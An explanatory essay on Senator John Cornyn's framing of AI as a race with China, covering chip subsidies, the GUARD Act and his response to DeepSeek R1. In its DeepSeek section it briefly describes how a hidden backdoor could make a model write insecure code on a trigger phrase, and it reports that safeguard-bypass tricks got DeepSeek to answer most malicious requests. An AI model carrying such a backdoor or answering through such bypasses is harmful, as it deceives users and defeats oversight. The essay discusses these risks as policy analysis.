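# John Cornyn on artificial intelligence as a contest between the United States and China

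## Cornyn's Senate role and his national-security view of AI

John Cornyn is a Republican senator from Texas who treats artificial intelligence mainly as a contest that the United States has to win against China. Texans first elected him to the Senate in 2002, after he served as a district judge, a justice of the Texas Supreme Court and state attorney general. From 2013 to 2019 he was the Republican whip, the second-ranking post in his party's Senate leadership. On 26 May 2026 he lost the Republican primary runoff to Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, whom President Trump had endorsed a week earlier. The Texas Tribune reported that Cornyn stays in office through early January 2027. He can vote and sponsor bills until then, but he will not be in the next Congress to advance them.

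Shortly before the current Congress opened in January 2025, Senator Cornyn announced his five committees: Foreign Relations, Budget, Judiciary, Finance and Intelligence. None of them oversees export controls, the rules that forbid selling certain technology abroad or require a government licence for it; the Senate Banking Committee does. In July 2022, it questioned the head of the responsible Commerce Department bureau at its hearing *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls* (2022). It held another hearing, on AI, in June 2026, and IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) describes senators of both parties asking whether the existing controls keep advanced chips out of China. Because Cornyn is not on the Banking Committee, he has to seek changes to the chip rules through letters, bills that other committees take up first, or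 amendments to the annual defense policy bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA).

### What the Intelligence Committee knows

His authority on China comes from his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Senate charges the committee with "continuing studies" of what the intelligence agencies do, according to *Committee Assignments*, a page by Senator Todd Young of Indiana, who is also a member. Cornyn's archived biography, *About John Cornyn*, adds that the committee oversees the agencies' programs and budgets, writes the bills that authorize their funding and can open formal inquiries. Much of this work happens in closed sessions, where members hear classified briefings that they may not repeat.

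At the annual hearing on worldwide threats, the agency heads testify in public for a couple of hours and then move to a closed session. In March 2025 Young asked John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, where the next point of technological friction with China would come. Ratcliffe mentioned quantum computing and quantum sensing and said he could answer "more fully in the classified setting", according to the transcript in Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*. The public heard only those two topics, with no evidence and no estimate of how far along China was.

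This makes a committee member's warnings hard to weigh. A senator who says that China is close behind in AI may be relying on a classified assessment or a newspaper, and listeners cannot tell which. In open session, though, Cornyn tends to argue from public material. His main figure on Chinese AI came from a university research center. In 2025 he read from an Associated Press investigation of Russian sabotage, and in 2026 he argued that "even based on open sources" the danger from Iran was plain. People can check these claims, and his seat on the committee is no reason to give them extra deference.

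### Why the contest runs through chips

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. To train it, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong its outputs are, adjusts every number slightly, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor is built for flexibility and does relatively few things at once, while an AI chip does thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Developers connect many thousands of these chips to train one large model. Running the finished model for the public requires the same kind of chip.

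In September 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the committee that the code behind Meta's own language model was "very simple" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). He said the expensive part was the numbers learned in training, which only large companies could afford to produce at the time. He added that university researchers had difficulty because they lacked the computing power.

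The US government can restrict the supply of leading AI chips because American companies, above all Nvidia, design them. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but they use American designs and some American tools, and the US claims legal authority over some foreign-made goods on that basis. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. It lists the items and destinations it wants to control, and a company must apply for a licence to ship a listed chip to a listed country, which the bureau can refuse. *Statement of Alan F. Estevez* (Estevez, 2022), given to the Banking Committee, describes the bureau's mission as covering national security, foreign policy and economic aims. These aims can conflict, since every refused sale costs an American company money.

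Controls of this sort are more likely to slow a rival than to stop it. Chinese developers can link larger numbers of weaker chips, which takes more electricity and time, or find methods that need less computation. They can also buy chips through third countries, as discussed at the Banking Committee's 2026 hearing. The main factual question behind Cornyn's policy is how long the controls delay China, and he asked a witness about this himself.

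### Cornyn at the hearings

The September 2023 hearing is the fullest open exchange on AI that Cornyn has had in the committee. In the first of his three questions, he said he had found in a quick search that AI's roots go back to 1956, and asked why everyone had started talking about it only now. LeCun answered that researchers had repeatedly underestimated the problem, and that the change came with deep learning, a set of techniques for training a machine on examples instead of programming it directly.

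Cornyn then asked Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's technology, why the government should regulate AI at all "as opposed to regulating the sectors where AI is actually used". Ding said rules by sector were a good starting point because AI in a nuclear power plant carries different risks from AI elsewhere, and he pointed to the European Union's list of high-risk uses. But he put large language models in "a murky area" where it is harder to compare the risks with those of older industries. Cornyn's question suggests that he leans toward leaving AI to the regulators who already oversee banks, hospitals or aircraft, though he did not state that position or return to the subject.

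Cornyn said Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had documented that American investors provided roughly $40 billion to Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, or 37 percent of those companies' capital. He and Bob Casey, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, had put a measure into that year's defense bill to make such investment visible, because "we are helping to finance our chief competitor globally, the PRC". He then asked how well export controls and investment transparency were working at "slowing down our principal competitor while we try to run faster".

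That last phrase comes closest to a doctrine in his committee remarks. Running faster covers the subsidies for American chip factories under the CHIPS laws, and slowing the competitor down covers limits on American sales to China and investment there. The phrase also rests on the assumption that the two countries are running the same race, so that a Chinese gain is an American loss.

Ding disputed that. He told Cornyn that transparency was worthwhile because the government needed a better picture of where the money went, but he was not sure the common assumption that whatever helps China hurts the United States held here. Companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu have many foreign investors, he said, and a good part of their profits flows back to the American economy, where it may pay for American productivity. This is a fair point about money but a weaker one about security, because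 returns to American investors do not undo whatever a Chinese company has built with the capital. Cornyn had asked whether the export controls were working, but Ding did not say before time ran out.

Cornyn has made the investment argument more bluntly on another occasion. "We, in effect, are financing our number one adversary," he told a panel of intelligence officials, according to Audacy, which also quoted him saying that American money had paid for the growth of China's military might. He called the flow of investment "relatively opaque to the intelligence community", which is unusual for a member of this committee to say in public. It also limits how much his access can add to the argument. If the agencies could not see where the money was going, their classified briefings could not have settled how much harm it did.

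Cornyn did not raise AI at the two most recent worldwide-threats hearings. On 25 March 2025, two months after the Chinese model DeepSeek had alarmed Washington, he used his turn to ask about Russia. He asked Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, to confirm that the war in Ukraine had raised the risk of escalation with NATO. He also asked a general whether more nuclear-armed states in Europe would make the world more dangerous, and the general said yes. Young asked about China's investments in AI, and Gabbard replied that China was having "a boom in their generative AI capability" and was competing very heavily with American systems.

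A year later the agencies had moved AI up their list of threats. Their 2026 threat assessment, released on 18 March, the day of the hearing, called AI a "defining technology", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Cornyn asked Ratcliffe whether Iran had given up its nuclear ambitions, and Ratcliffe said the intelligence showed the contrary. Cornyn spent the rest of his time with Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, on terrorist attacks and the Democrats' refusal to fund the Department of Homeland Security. His own summary of the day, *Cornyn Questions Trump Admin on Iran, Effects of Democrats’ DHS Shutdown* (2026), lists the same two topics, and he does not mention AI or China in the transcript, Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026).

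This doesn't show much, because senators get about five minutes each, a war with Iran was three weeks old in March 2026, and the closed sessions may have gone differently. Still, it leaves the public record of Cornyn's views thin. The committee's reports and the agencies' assessments can't fill that gap, because they give institutional views that he may not fully share. In his July 2025 statement praising the annual intelligence bill, *Cornyn-Supported Annual Intelligence Bill Passes Committee* (2025), Cornyn named espionage, drugs and cybersecurity, but not AI.

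### The GUARD Act

The one law on military AI that bears his name is a modest one. On 11 December 2025 Cornyn and Ted Cruz, the other senator from Texas, introduced the Growing University AI Research for Defense Act, or GUARD Act. It lets the Secretary of Defense set up one or more National Security and Defense AI Institutes at American universities. According to the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act of 2025* (2025), an institute could use federal money to

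- assemble secure data sets for training and testing AI systems,
- run testbeds where users can evaluate a system before they deploy it,
- give researchers access to computing power and software engineers,
- carry out research and teaching on problems of national security.

Awards would last five years, with one possible renewal, and universities would compete for them.

In *Cornyn, Cruz Introduce Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Senator Cornyn presented the bill as an answer to President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which had called for turning the senior military colleges into centers of AI research and training. These colleges are six universities, including Texas A&M, that train a corps of cadets alongside their civilian students. Cornyn said the institute would help the armed forces adopt new technology and "maintain America's decision-making advantage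 over foreign adversaries". He seems to mean that commanders with better AI would understand a situation and act on it sooner than the other side.

Cornyn did not name China, but Cruz, who also backs the bill, said in the same release that for the Chinese Communist Party to "win the race to AI would be catastrophic for American interests". Cruz's statement also appears in Senator Cruz's *Sens. Cruz, Cornyn Introduce Legislation to Advance Defense Innovation and Artificial Intelligence*.

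The measure became law within days as part of the NDAA. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican in the House, had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Growing University AI Research for Defense Act* (2025), on 18 September. The House had already passed its version in the NDAA by the time Cornyn announced his own bill. Trump signed the NDAA on 18 December, with the institute in section 224, so Cornyn's separate bill was no longer needed.

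Cornyn's description of the law goes further than its text. Senator Cornyn's *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states in its headline that the law "will establish" an institute, and the release places it at a senior military college. The enacted text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025), says that the Secretary "may establish" one or more. It specifies no amount of funding, and it opens the competition to any American university that does research sponsored by the Defense Department, a far larger group than the six military colleges.

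Texas has an obvious interest in who wins the institute. Texas A&M University describes itself as "exceptionally qualified" to lead it, and local station WTAW's *Texas A&M Is In The Running For A Federal Military Institute* treats the university as a contender. The university's *Advancing AI for National Impact* also advertises a "National Security AI Institute", but it is unclear whether this is the institute that section 224 authorizes. Bringing research money home is an ordinary part of a senator's job, and the military case for the institute may still be sound. But the potential benefit to Texas makes the GUARD Act weaker evidence of a strategic conviction about China than Cornyn's work on investment, where he had no such funding to win for the state.

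### Dangers from AI itself

AI can do harm whichever country leads. People can misuse it, it can fail inside a weapon or a power plant, and its makers could lose control of it. Other senators raised some of these risks at the 2023 hearing. Ron Wyden of Oregon asked who would be accountable when an intelligence analysis produced with AI turned out to be wrong, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked about weapons that select and attack targets without a human in the loop. Cornyn came closest to raising such risks when he asked about regulating by sector, but Ding brought up the hazards in that exchange.

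The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists under Cornyn's name a bill on AI misuse, the PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill deals with child sexual abuse material in the data that developers use to train their models, a harm unrelated to China. The testbeds in the GUARD Act would also serve safety, since testing can reveal failures before a system is used in the field, but Cornyn argued for them on grounds of military advantage.

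Cornyn did not mention loss of human control over AI when he spoke at the three hearings or in his statements on the GUARD Act.

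## Chip factories and the race with China

Cornyn has mainly sought to outpace China by paying companies to build chip factories, or fabs, in the United States. He made the case most fully in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China*, an op-ed published in the Dallas Morning News on 10 July 2026, about six weeks after he lost his primary.

Cornyn writes that AI systems run on enormous numbers of computers, which need "unthinkable quantities of semiconductors". Whoever can make powerful chips quickly and at a reasonable price "will dominate the AI playing field". The United States has a slight lead over China in chip design, but it has fallen behind in manufacturing, and Taiwan now makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. China could invade Taiwan and cut the West off from those chips, much as Iran has choked off oil through the Strait of Hormuz. The US therefore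 needs its own chip factories, and Cornyn credits the CHIPS laws with giving it "a fighting chance".

In a floor speech on 23 June, which his office published as *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026), Cornyn said that advanced chips train the AI that will determine how "everything from our weapons systems to our industrial economy" works.

The op-ed's own numbers contradict the claim about dominance. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, yet Cornyn describes a "two-way race" that doesn't include Taiwan. American developers have built their AI largely on chips from Taiwanese fabs. They need access to chips, and as long as the supply is safe, it matters much less who owns the factory or where it stands.

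The worry about supply is the better argument, because a war over Taiwan would threaten access to chips however good American designs are. But China would also suffer if Taiwan's fabs stopped, since its factories assemble much of the world's electronics. A deliberate cutoff is therefore less attractive to Beijing than the comparison with Hormuz implies, though a war could stop the fabs even if nobody wanted that.

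### How AI entered the argument

Senator Cornyn and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020. Cornyn spoke of communications, defense computing, jobs and reliance on other countries, and did not give AI as a reason. The bill offered a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories and equipment and $10 billion to match state and local incentives. When the Senate voted 96 to 4 to add it to that year's defense bill, Cornyn talked about supply chains and the pandemic.

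Cornyn brought AI into his case for chip factories gradually. In a May 2021 floor speech, *S. 1260* (2021), he listed it with electric cars and robotics as an industry that China wanted to dominate, but his examples of what a chip shortage would hurt were cars, phones and missile defense. By February 2022, in *CHIPS for America Act* (2022), he had nearly completed the Taiwan argument, including the comparison with Hormuz, but he didn't mention AI there or in *USICA* (2022) that April. In May, in *Semiconductors* (2022), he listed AI with 5G and quantum computing as things that would raise demand for chips. In March 2023, in *Semiconductors* (2023), he told the Senate that supporting AI was "useless if we can't get access to the technology we need".

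So Cornyn already wanted the program for other reasons before he cited AI. He more or less concedes this in the op-ed, where he says the CHIPS laws have "proven to be fortuitous investments". AI may still be a good reason for the program. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that the value of world chip sales was 79 percent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier.

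In April 2022 Cornyn said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted to be *ready* to invade Taiwan by 2027, and that nobody could rely on the date. The later op-ed is less cautious, describing Xi as "threatening to take over Taiwan as soon as 2027".

### The figures

Cornyn compares Taiwan's 90 percent with America's 12 percent, but the first figure covers only the most advanced chips and the second covers all chipmaking capacity, old and new. He gives the 12 percent as the share "today", but BCG, a consulting firm, used it in work from around 2020, along with 37 percent for 1990. The Congressional Research Service puts the American share at about 10 percent in 2022. Cornyn quoted the 37 percent correctly in 2023, but in the op-ed he rounds it to "nearly 40%" and, in the next paragraph, to "nearly half".

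Cornyn's figure for Taiwan's share of chip production has also changed. In April 2022 he said Taiwan made 63 percent of the most advanced chips and Asia as a whole made 92 percent. Eleven months later he attributed the 92 percent to Taiwan alone. By either figure, Taiwan's lead is large enough to make other countries dependent on it, but its share varies with the definition of "most advanced" and is best treated as approximate.

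The US lost share after 1990 largely because other countries built capacity faster, so the falling share also doesn't mean that American fabs make fewer chips. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), US capacity will roughly triple in the decade to 2032, but the American share will still reach only 14 percent, which would require world capacity to more than double.

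Cornyn's account of the money is close to the law. He says the two acts provided $40 billion for manufacturing and $13 billion for research and workforce development. Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, break down the $52.7 billion that Congress appropriated for semiconductors in 2022:

- $39 billion for manufacturing incentives,
- $11 billion for research and development at the Commerce Department,
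- $2 billion for defense research and related work,
- $500 million for cooperation with other countries,
- $200 million for workforce and education.

All of this came from the 2022 law, because the earlier law only authorized the program. Cornyn leaves out the tax credit, which may be the larger subsidy for some companies. It began at 25 percent of what a company invests in fabs and chipmaking equipment, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. By comparison, Samsung's grant covers 12.8 percent of the expected cost of its Texas projects.

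The op-ed is most wrong about the cause of the decline in the US share, which Cornyn blames on the Chinese government's "aggressive approach." Production of the most advanced chips went to Taiwan and South Korea. Sargent and colleagues attribute the shift to subsidies from other governments, lower operating costs, the pull of East Asia's electronics industry, and American firms that gave up their own fabs to concentrate on design. In a 2020 release reproduced in MCADCafe's *Study Finds Federal Incentives Domestic Semiconductor Manufacturing Would Strengthen America Chip Production*, the chip industry's trade association also put most of the blame on incentives from competing governments, though it was asking for subsidies at the time and so had a reason to stress that cause.

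Cornyn used to give a version of this explanation himself. In 2021 he said the US relied on Taiwan "because it is a low-cost provider", and that it had been a mistake to think only cost mattered. China has spent heavily, about $150 billion by Sargent and colleagues' count, but in 2023 its companies were still making mostly generic chips. Chinese policy doesn't explain the last three decades well, though it is a reason to worry about the next one.

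### What the Texas plants make

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means newer and denser circuitry. The two Texas companies Cornyn names differ widely by this measure.

Samsung is building two fabs in Taylor, near Austin, to make 2nm logic chips, which do calculations. Its award is worth up to $4.745 billion and also supports a research fab in Taylor and an expansion in Austin. In *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the program, lists AI as one market for the Taylor chips, along with cars, communications, defense and high-performance computing. The first known product is Tesla's AI5, an AI processor for self-driving systems. Nam (2026) reported in July, in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, that Samsung had finished the chip's design.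 Samsung also has a $16.5 billion contract for its successor, the AI6.

These chips run AI inside Tesla's products, which is a different business from the data-center chips that Cornyn talked about in June. The Taylor factory may eventually make data-center chips too, since Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, mentions possible orders from the chip designer Broadcom. Liang also warns that Samsung still has to prove it can make enough working chips at a steady rate.

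Texas Instruments' new fabs in Sherman, by contrast, are for 65nm to 130nm analog and embedded chips, according to NIST's *CHIPS For America Awards in Texas*. Analog chips handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage, and embedded processors control a single device. The first Sherman fab was in production by December 2025, and Electronics360's *TI ramps volume production at Texas fab in US manufacturing push* (2025) lists phones, cars and industrial robots among the uses. AI data centers also need some of these kinds of chips, for example to manage power, but none of them is an AI processor. Cornyn mentions the company's $1.6 billion award when describing what is happening "back home", though only $900 million of it is for Sherman. The award also pays for a fab in Utah, according to NIST.

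Nationally, the program is more closely connected to AI. The Congressional Research Service calculates that about 59 percent of the award money went to leading-edge logic and 20 percent to leading-edge memory, which AI servers use in large quantities. Only 10 percent went to older kinds of chips. If Cornyn wanted to show that the CHIPS laws help with AI, Arizona would have been a better example than Sherman.

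Cornyn also overstates how many jobs the investments created. In June he said Texas had more than 42,000 semiconductor jobs "thanks to these investments", but that is the state's whole chip workforce, and Samsung has made chips there since 1996. NIST expects the Samsung projects to create about 3,500 manufacturing jobs and 12,000 temporary construction jobs, and it estimates a little over 2,000 manufacturing jobs for all of the Texas Instruments projects, including those in Utah. The two awards might therefore account for about 5,500 permanent jobs, many of which don't exist yet. In the op-ed, he boasts of the workforce but doesn't attribute all of it to the laws.

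### How far the US has got

In 2022 Cornyn repeatedly told the Senate that the US made "zero" of the most advanced chips. Several companies have since set out to make them in the US, though most are behind their original schedules. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, except Samsung's latest date, which comes from Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

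| Fab | First target for production | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2027 |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York (memory) | 2028 | late 2030 |

Reports conflict on when Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, would start production. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, wrote in September that the fab had started ahead of schedule, but the Free Press Journal said in November that trial operations would begin in December and mass production in 2027. The two reports may be describing different stages.

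The fabs will not be much protection by 2027, the year Cornyn warns about. For the longer run, the industry forecast in 2024 that the US would have 28 percent of world capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, as Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association projects rapid expansion in U.S. capacity* reported. "Advanced" here means anything below 10nm, a much looser standard than the 2nm chips planned for Taylor.

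### The argument over subsidies

Cornyn was somewhat reluctant to support subsidies. At a public event in July 2020 he called them "a little bit uncomfortable" for people raised to believe in free markets, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Pay Semiconductor Makers To Compete Vs China* (2020). His case for them rests on cost, and in his July 2022 speech, *Semiconductors* (2022), he cited TSMC's estimate that making high-end chips costs about 30 percent less in Taiwan. A company that builds where it is cheapest doesn't bear the losses a blockade would cause everyone else, so the government has to make up the difference if it wants fabs at home. I see no fault in the economic reasoning, but TSMC was hoping for a grant when it supplied the estimate.

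Whether the subsidies caused the construction is harder to determine. Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, nine months before Congress funded the program. Cornyn, speaking about TSMC's Arizona plant, explained such early moves by saying that companies were counting on the money. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research supports his explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the paper, chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the funding. But demand also affects when companies build. TSMC moved its second Arizona fab up from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI, while Intel delayed its Ohio project, citing market demand, despite an award of nearly $7.9 billion.

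Critics on the right attacked the program. In February 2022 the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial titled "The Be More Like China Act", and Cornyn answered it on the Senate floor the same day. A year later he argued that China props up favored industries, whereas the US was protecting a supply chain vital to its defense. That distinction is about purpose, since the methods are much the same. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and said tariffs would work better.

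Cornyn leaves that out of the op-ed, where he praises the Trump administration for refocusing the program and accuses the Biden administration of having "hijacked" it for diversity policies. In 2023 he complained about a rule requiring applicants for large grants to submit a childcare plan. The Congressional Research Service traces the delays mainly to late federal money, a shortage of skilled workers, customer demand and environmental review, but says fewer criteria might speed up the awards. Cornyn writes that the laws were never meant to create "a government command economy in the model of China". He doesn't mention that the Trump administration converted Intel's funding into a 9.9 percent stake in the company in August 2025.

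### Is it a race?

The Journal's editorial was about Cornyn's legislation, and Jeffrey Ding questioned his view of China in person at the 2023 hearing. Two later challenges concern the idea of an AI race in general and don't address Cornyn.

At the Texas Tribune Festival in September 2026, Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican in the House, said that winning the race was "an imperative" and warned against regulating too much. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, called the argument about beating China false. Foxhall and Dey (2026) report in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* that Hyams said China regulates AI tightly and bases much of its work on American models, because the US has far more computing power. He argued that if America slowed down, China would too, like a water skier behind a motorboat.

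This works only while China depends on American models, and Hyams attributes that dependence to the American lead in computing power. Someone who accepts Hyams's point therefore has a reason to protect the supply of chips, as Cornyn wants. The point counts against using China as an excuse to avoid regulation, but Cornyn doesn't do that in the op-ed.

The other challenge came the same week from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and 16 colleagues. They urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use the most powerful AI models, with human control over autonomous systems and technical means of checking compliance. The senators still want American leadership. "Protecting American safety and leadership in AI will require international cooperation", they wrote in their letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell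 & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

Arrington responds to such proposals by saying he doesn't trust China, and he called UN-style governance "disastrous". "Zero risk means we lose," he said. Distrust is a good reason to insist on verification, which the senators had asked for, but a weaker reason not to negotiate. Cornyn's op-ed doesn't discuss agreed limits. The chip factories he supports would be useful with or without an agreement, because a secure supply of chips doesn't commit the US to building AI as fast as it can.

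## Cornyn's response to DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released an AI model called R1 and let anyone download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That makes R1 an open-weight model, though Cornyn and much of the press call it "open-source". R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which helps with mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said R1 matched or outperformed the best American models and had cost far less to make.

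The news shook markets around the world. American companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and a cheap rival raised the question of whether they needed to. Congress also worried about export controls, because a Chinese company seemed to have caught up even though the Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Federal agencies and congressional offices banned their staff from using DeepSeek, but NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found no agreement in Congress on what else to do.

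### Cornyn's first reaction

Cornyn's first comments appeared in the Bloomberg Government report on 29 January. "Somebody suggested to me this morning that China may be lying," he said. Another possibility, he said, was that the Chinese had "come up with a new technology that's less intensive on chips and electricity". He called DeepSeek the "latest episode" in the technology war with China, but thought its open model was "good news", since American companies could build on it, "if in fact, it is valid".

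His guess about a less demanding technology was a good one. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two ways of saving computation. They started from an earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion, or about 5.5 percent, do any work on a given piece of text. They then taught it to reason by trial and error. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and for problems with a definite solution a program checked whether each answer was right. Each answer then got a score relative to the others in its group:

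score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above zero and less likely to produce the rest. An older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards, but DeepSeek did not use a second model. An experimental version of R1 improved its score on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training.

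Anyone with enough hardware could confirm that R1 worked. The claim about cost is harder to check, because the downloaded weights don't show how many chips DeepSeek used to train them or what it paid. Guo and colleagues list "sufficient computational resources" among their method's requirements, so chips still mattered.

The claim that R1 matched the best American models was somewhat overstated. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of test scores, and by that measure R1 was 130 days behind the best publicly available proprietary models when it came out.

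Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice chair and Cornyn's partner on the first chip bill, also doubted that DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. But he was less optimistic than Cornyn about open models. He accepted that nobody could put "the genie back in the bottle", but he cited "security concerns" and wanted to keep China from getting America's most advanced models. Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration, whose AI policies he said had "impeded" American leadership. Those policies are a poor explanation for R1, which was still behind the leading models and owed much of its success to DeepSeek's own engineering.

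Cornyn's optimism is closer to what Jeffrey Ding told him in 2023 than to the senator's own view of AI as a race. American companies share in the gain if they can use what DeepSeek made.

Cornyn didn't say how he expected companies to build on R1. They could adapt its weights, or they could apply the training method described in its paper to an American model. The second option would let them benefit from DeepSeek's research without running a Chinese model.

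### The letter to Lutnick

Six months later Cornyn signed a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that was much more suspicious in tone. Ted Budd of North Carolina led it, and the other signers were Bill Cassidy, Marsha Blackburn, Jon Husted, John Curtis and Todd Young, all Republicans. The wording therefore isn't Cornyn's alone, and his signature doesn't show which parts mattered most to him.

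The letter, dated 1 August 2025, opens by quoting a press report that US officials believe DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that it shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus (U.S. Senate, 2025). A Reuters story on the letter attributes the claim of military support to an unnamed senior US official (BusinessWorld, 2025).

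Some of its other evidence is easier to check. Soon after R1's release, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. A Wall Street Journal reporter got R1 to write a social media campaign encouraging self-harm among teenage girls and give instructions for a bioweapon attack.

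The senators thought it "probable" that DeepSeek hadn't tested R1 thoroughly for such dangers before release. Guo and colleagues report safety tests but don't make clear whether DeepSeek ran them before the release. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, roughly equal to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and concede that further training could remove a public model's protections.

The letter cites a RAND paper dated July 2024 for an instruction that Xi Jinping gave in April 2025, so either the source or one of the dates is wrong.

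The senators asked the Commerce Department to look for "potential backdoors or vulnerabilities" in Chinese open models, and in particular to identify

- threats from data that applications send back to servers in China,
- known or likely cases of the models passing American data to the Chinese military or to companies tied to it or to state surveillance,
- how the department would use its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, to investigate harm from applications built on R1 and similar models,
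- any findings that Chinese developers had improperly obtained export-controlled chips or broken the terms of use of American models.

They also wanted a briefing for Congress. They didn't ask for a ban, although Senator Jon Husted had introduced a bill with Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, to keep DeepSeek off federal devices, according to his office's *Husted, Republicans to Commerce Secretary* (2025).

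The last item on the list concerns Cornyn's question of whether China was lying. If DeepSeek had more good chips than it admitted, or had copied from American models, R1 would be less impressive and its reported cost less believable. The unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say DeepSeek didn't include such text on purpose. This is the company's own account, and it covers only the base model, before the training that turned it into R1.

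### Weights at home and data sent to China

In January Cornyn welcomed the idea of American companies building on DeepSeek's work, and in August he signed a letter requesting an investigation into how applications "built atop R1" might harm Americans. The two responses are in tension but compatible. His condition in January was that the technology be valid, meaning that it works, and one can find a model useful and still want it inspected. The responses would conflict if he wanted to stop American companies from using the weights, but he didn't call for that in the letter.

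The letter blurs the distinction between using DeepSeek's app and running its models independently, which carry different risks. The app sends every question to the company, but someone who downloads the weights can run them on a computer in Texas without any contact with DeepSeek. CAISI ran a later DeepSeek model this way, on cloud servers.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or online service | Weights on the user's own machines |
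|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek receives the user's data | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| DeepSeek leaks stored conversations | Yes | No, if it never received them |
| An outsider tricks the model into harming its user | Yes | Yes |
| A user gets dangerous help from the model | Yes, though DeepSeek can add filters | Yes, and the user can remove safeguards |
| Answers repeat Chinese state propaganda | Yes | Yes, unless further training removes it |
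| The model hides harmful behavior learned in training | Possible | Possible |

The letter's first two requests mainly concern DeepSeek's service, as does the database that Wiz found. A company can avoid those problems by running the weights itself, but its customers may not know whether it does. An American app "built atop R1" could run the model on the company's own servers or send every question to DeepSeek.

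Hidden behavior is the hardest risk to rule out. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then, for example, write insecure code. Nobody can find such a backdoor by reading the model's billions of weights, and ordinary tests may never include the phrase.

The senators compared the danger to that posed by Huawei, whose equipment Congress had paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The comparison fits DeepSeek's online service better than its downloadable model weights. Network equipment normally depends on its maker for updates, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep using the same file and control what the computer running it can connect to.

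### What the government's tests found

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, two months after the letter. It was responding to Trump's AI Action Plan, so the senators can't take the credit. The center compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tests, some public and some private. These are the main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

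- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- When the testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
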